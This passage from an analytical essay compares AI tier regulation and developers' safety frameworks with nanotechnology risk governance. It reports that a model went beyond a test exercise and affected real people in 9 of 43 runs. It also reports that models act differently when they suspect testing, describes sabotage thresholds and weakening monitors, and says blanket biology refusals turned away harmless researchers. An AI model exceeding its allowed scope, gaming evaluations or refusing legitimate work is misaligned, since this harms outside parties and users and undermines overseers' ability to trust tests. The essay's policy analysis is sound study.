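The frames and the compute tiers both put heavier demands on an upper category before anyone has measured harm. Renn and Roco sorted products by how they behave and how well experts understand them, whereas legislators chose compute and revenue as proxies, largely because they are countable.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes a good case for measuring compute. They argue that compute tends to rise with capability and that developers can estimate it before training begins, at little cost. Outsiders can check the number against the chips and time a company used. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter to select models for a closer look, but thought it a poor basis for deciding what precautions a model needs.

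The nanotechnology case offers one argument for setting tiers by computing power. A company facing expensive duties would have contested every judgement about whether its product was active or passive, but a calculation of computing power is much harder to dispute. Vermeer likewise thought that nuclear-style controls might suit dangerous AI if such AI takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

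Critics object that the amount of computing used to train a model may have little to do with its danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less training, and a model can also improve by doing more computation when it answers, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing an earlier California bill in 2024, warning that a focus on the largest models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

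This is close to Davies's complaint about weight thresholds in European chemicals law. Compute is the tonnage of AI law.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, missing small models that have become capable while still covering large ones that have become ordinary. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, whereas hardly any existed when EU negotiators agreed on that threshold in late 2023. Nanotechnology has no natural size cutoff either. Chemicals regulators generally use a limit of 100 nanometres, while the US Food and Drug Administration considers some drug materials up to 1,000.

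The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This difference could matter a lot, because the experts Microsoft consulted agreed that early design choices in testing regimes are hard to undo.

Revenue is a weaker proxy for danger than compute, though it indicates which firms can afford compliance staff and spares small ones. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would be exempt from California's framework duty even if it had trained the world's most powerful model.

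Compute seems a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first. The EU uses it roughly this way, as a presumption that either side can challenge. The states build it into the definition, so a developer above the threshold can't contest its status, and a regulator can't add a worrying model that falls below it.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a different trigger. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law under which a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

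The wait would be fairly pure anticipatory regulation, because it would apply before anyone had shown that the model did harm. It would also depend on what the model can do and what the company uses it for, which is closer to the white paper's way of sorting than a compute threshold is. It has the same difficulty as the white paper's approach, since someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger". A company that wanted to avoid the wait would presumably release many slightly stronger models.

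David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can absorb the cost of evaluators and assessments more easily than smaller rivals, and Amodei runs one of the large ones. It applies less to the waiting period, because a delay of two or three months hurts the leading company most and gives its rivals time to catch up. Roco had a similar interest in nanotechnology in 2006. Such an interest is a reason to check a proposal closely, but it doesn't justify rejecting the proposal unread.

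### Operations, revenue and purpose

AI laws use different criteria to assign tiers. In the EU, a system's purpose determines its use tier, while training compute or a Commission decision puts a model in the upper model tier. California and New York use compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones among them. Illinois also places its duties on large frontier developers. A model's behavior matters directly only when the Commission considers placing it in the upper tier.

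Companies mostly determine their own tiers, by adding up their computing operations and revenue or by classifying their products. The European Commission can overrule them on models, and national authorities can overrule them on high-risk systems. Because a model's cumulative compute can only grow, a model moves up a tier more easily than down. It can leave the EU's upper tier if the Commission accepts an argument for removing it or raises the threshold, but a better understanding of the model does not move it automatically. In California, a developer can leave the large category if its revenue falls. A system can change tier when its purpose changes.

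The duties are testing, documentation, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, and they fall mainly on companies, as they do under the nanomaterial rules. The EU will also require public bodies and some private users to write their own assessments of how certain high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights. These loosely resemble the white paper's concern assessment, but none of the four laws makes public debate a condition for releasing a model.

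## AI developers' tiers based on tested capabilities

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework but mostly let them decide what it contains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written one before either law existed. All three use capability thresholds, which are tier boundaries based on what a model can do, according to tests or the company's judgment. These thresholds are closer to the white paper's method than counting training operations is, because Renn and Roco also looked at how a product behaves, not what went into making it.

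### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) centers on four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

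The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, starting with AI companies. The fourth covers automated research, especially on AI. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve ninefold in a year would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

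OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

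In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to meet legal requirements, keeping this framework as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its tiers in April 2025, when it decided to handle the risk through its terms of service instead, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new list matches the four risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so OpenAI seems to have restored manipulation because of the law.

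Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The company runs early-warning tests to detect models approaching these levels. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added a lower set, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger assessment and precautions once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The lower set roughly matches the transition zone that participants in Zurich wanted between the two frames.

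| Developer | Levels | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters, access controls, security, regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Safeguards before release, or during development |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and Critical | Internal governance body | Early precautions, then a safety case and tighter security |

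None of the three converts a test score directly into a tier. Anthropic gave up pre-specified tests in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. It now asks its staff to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. This is scientifically sensible, but it gives the person making the argument a good deal of discretion.

### The promise to pause

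Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and will not commit to taking the latter on its own.

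Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. The argument has some force, but every company in a race can make it. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, noted Google DeepMind's position that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely. The IRGC had a similar concern about voluntary codes for nanotechnology.

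Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is when all competitors at that level can make a strong case for their own safety and Anthropic has yet to match them. The first condition will be hard to meet because several laboratories are a few months apart, and the second depends on competitors disclosing the evidence for their safety.

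Anthropic can also pause without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This is more than any nanomaterials company did under the voluntary programmes. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether it resumed too soon.

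### Two thresholds for biological weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold. The safeguards at that level include classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, makes exceptions for trusted users and protects the model against theft.

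The higher threshold has been harder to judge. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic decided that it did not reach the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

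*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety documents, quotes the results of a test in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on a demanding research task. Some teams worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and others on rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misidentified small variations on existing work as new ideas.

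These results fit Anthropic's verdict. The threshold is about replacing a rare specialist, and an assistant with poor judgement does not do that, however many days it saves. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic had also redefined the threshold in late May, shortly before Mythos 5 came out, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but it is awkward for a company to change a threshold just as its models approach it.

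Crossing the line would also commit Anthropic to less than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that the industry protect models above the line to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most attacks by states. Its own plan commits it only to extend safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

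### One model, two products

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic says that in the June versions, a less capable model answered risky questions put to Fable.

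Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Blocking these questions kept the model available to everybody else, but it also turned away many harmless biologists.

The controls therefore depend on the customer as well as the model. Of Renn and Roco's instruments, only containment resembles this, and Davies's case for regulating products instead of materials comes closer. In his example, carbon nanotubes are locked inside plastic, much as Fable sits behind Anthropic's filters. However, millions of people are trying to get around those filters, and anyone who stole the model would have it without them.

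The biology tiers also involve hardly any ambiguity in the white paper's sense. Almost everyone agrees that helping people build new plagues is bad, so the dispute is about evidence. Like the targeted cancer drug, these tiers involve the uncertainty of Frame 2 without the argument over values.

### Agents and active nanostructures

The IRGC's frames and AI developers' frameworks both classify technologies by what they can do, and both allow for ones that nobody has built yet. Anthropic, for example, wrote its first threshold for automated AI research in 2024, when its models were far from reaching it.

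Both also allow for revision as evidence arrives. Anthropic's early policy had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic changed the threshold into a prompt for further testing, because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not need stronger safeguards. Renn and Roco hoped a Frame 2 item would move to simpler treatment in almost exactly this way.

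AI agents offer a more specific parallel. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing what to do next. Testing an active nanostructure only in its first state may miss what matters, and an agent's later steps likewise depend on what it encounters in earlier ones. Apollo Research (2026), a laboratory that tests models for deception, argued that this makes agents "fundamentally harder to predict, verify, or contain".

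The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model stayed within bounds in the other 34, so a tester who stopped after a few runs could easily have seen nothing wrong.

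The resemblance is only an analogy, because the mechanisms differ. A chemist can measure in advance the acidity at which the fats in an RNA medicine change, but nobody can list in advance the conditions that would change an agent's behavior, because an agent responds to the content of whatever it reads.

The transistor problem also arises in the analogy. An agent that books meeting rooms acts over many steps, so a rule based only on changing behaviour would put it in the upper tier. The developers avoid this by asking whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and on this point their frameworks improve on the white paper.

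### Who takes part

Frame 2 relied on scenarios and public deliberation. The developers write scenarios, which they call threat models, and test against them, but they leave out the public deliberation. Renn and Roco wanted stakeholders on the screening board, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and one officer make the final decision. The board of directors and a trust that appoints some of the directors see the decision, but it needs their approval only if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway.

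For biology this may not matter much, since a citizens' panel would add little to a dispute over laboratory results. It matters more for automated AI research, because whether anyone should build systems that design their own successors is a question about what people want, even if the systems work perfectly. This is about as clear a Frame 2 question as AI has produced, but Anthropic's policy treats it as a matter of measuring speed.

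Even the measurement is in dispute. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic uses a different measure. Since July, it has compared actual progress with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. If other causes slow the field down while AI speeds it up, the threshold stays uncrossed. Later in November, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

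Amodei wants legislators to consider the question of pace, which would at least move it out of the company and closer to the public.

### Upwards, and quickly

Renn and Roco expected items to move down from Frame 2 as researchers came to understand them. The leading AI products mostly move up the tiers, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. This happens even if no single model changes tier, since each new model is a separate item. Knowledge about one model also goes out of date when the next arrives, whereas twenty years of toxicology research on titanium dioxide still applies to that material.

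AI models also succeed one another faster than the generations of nanotechnology, which Roco put about five years apart. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by mid-November. It publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release and replace a model between two reports, although it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy itself went through five versions between February and July.

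A screening board with outside members could hardly have met in that time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing the models.

### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests are reliable only if a thing behaves in the test as it will in use. A nanoparticle may not, since it may clump in a laboratory dish and spread out in a lung. Its behavior changes with its physical surroundings, whereas an AI model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

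A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on this awareness by reading its internal states, and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company offered little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

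This problem makes the evidence behind the sabotage threshold weaker than the evidence behind the weapons thresholds. A model would have to do badly on purpose to spoil a test of ability, such as the biology exercise, but it could spoil a test for sabotage just by behaving well when it detects signs that it is being observed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

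Some developers have responded by bringing in outsiders. METR reviewed the sabotage section of Anthropic's risk report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers had only the report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. According to Amodei, Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company who have access similar to an employee's. This is an improvement, but when outsiders run the same tests, the model is just as likely to suspect that it is being tested.

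Monitoring after release handles this problem better because it observes the real use that tests try to imitate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, once staff were using the model under observation. The institute concludes that developers should release models in stages and keep renewing their permission to operate. Monitoring can also detect possible misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons.

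This is the resilience that IRGC wanted from Frame 2, and AI companies are much better placed to provide it than paint manufacturers, who can't track their particles once the paint is sold. But monitors work largely by reading a model's actions and written reasoning, and AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### The developers' answers to the three questions

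A model's tier depends on what it can do, which company staff judge from tests, expert trials and observed use. Only severe harms count toward the tier. The customer's identity then determines which version of the model is available, so two people can face different controls on the same system.

Company executives, rather than a regulator, assign each model's tier, with advice from their own staff and some outside review. The company assesses each new model and usually places it in the same tier as its predecessor or a higher one. The company can also change the threshold for a tier, as Anthropic has done more than once in 2026.

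The duties all fall on the developer: filters, access controls, protection against theft, monitoring and public reports. State laws can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, but the developer may rewrite that framework. None of the three companies has to ask the public whether it wants the model.
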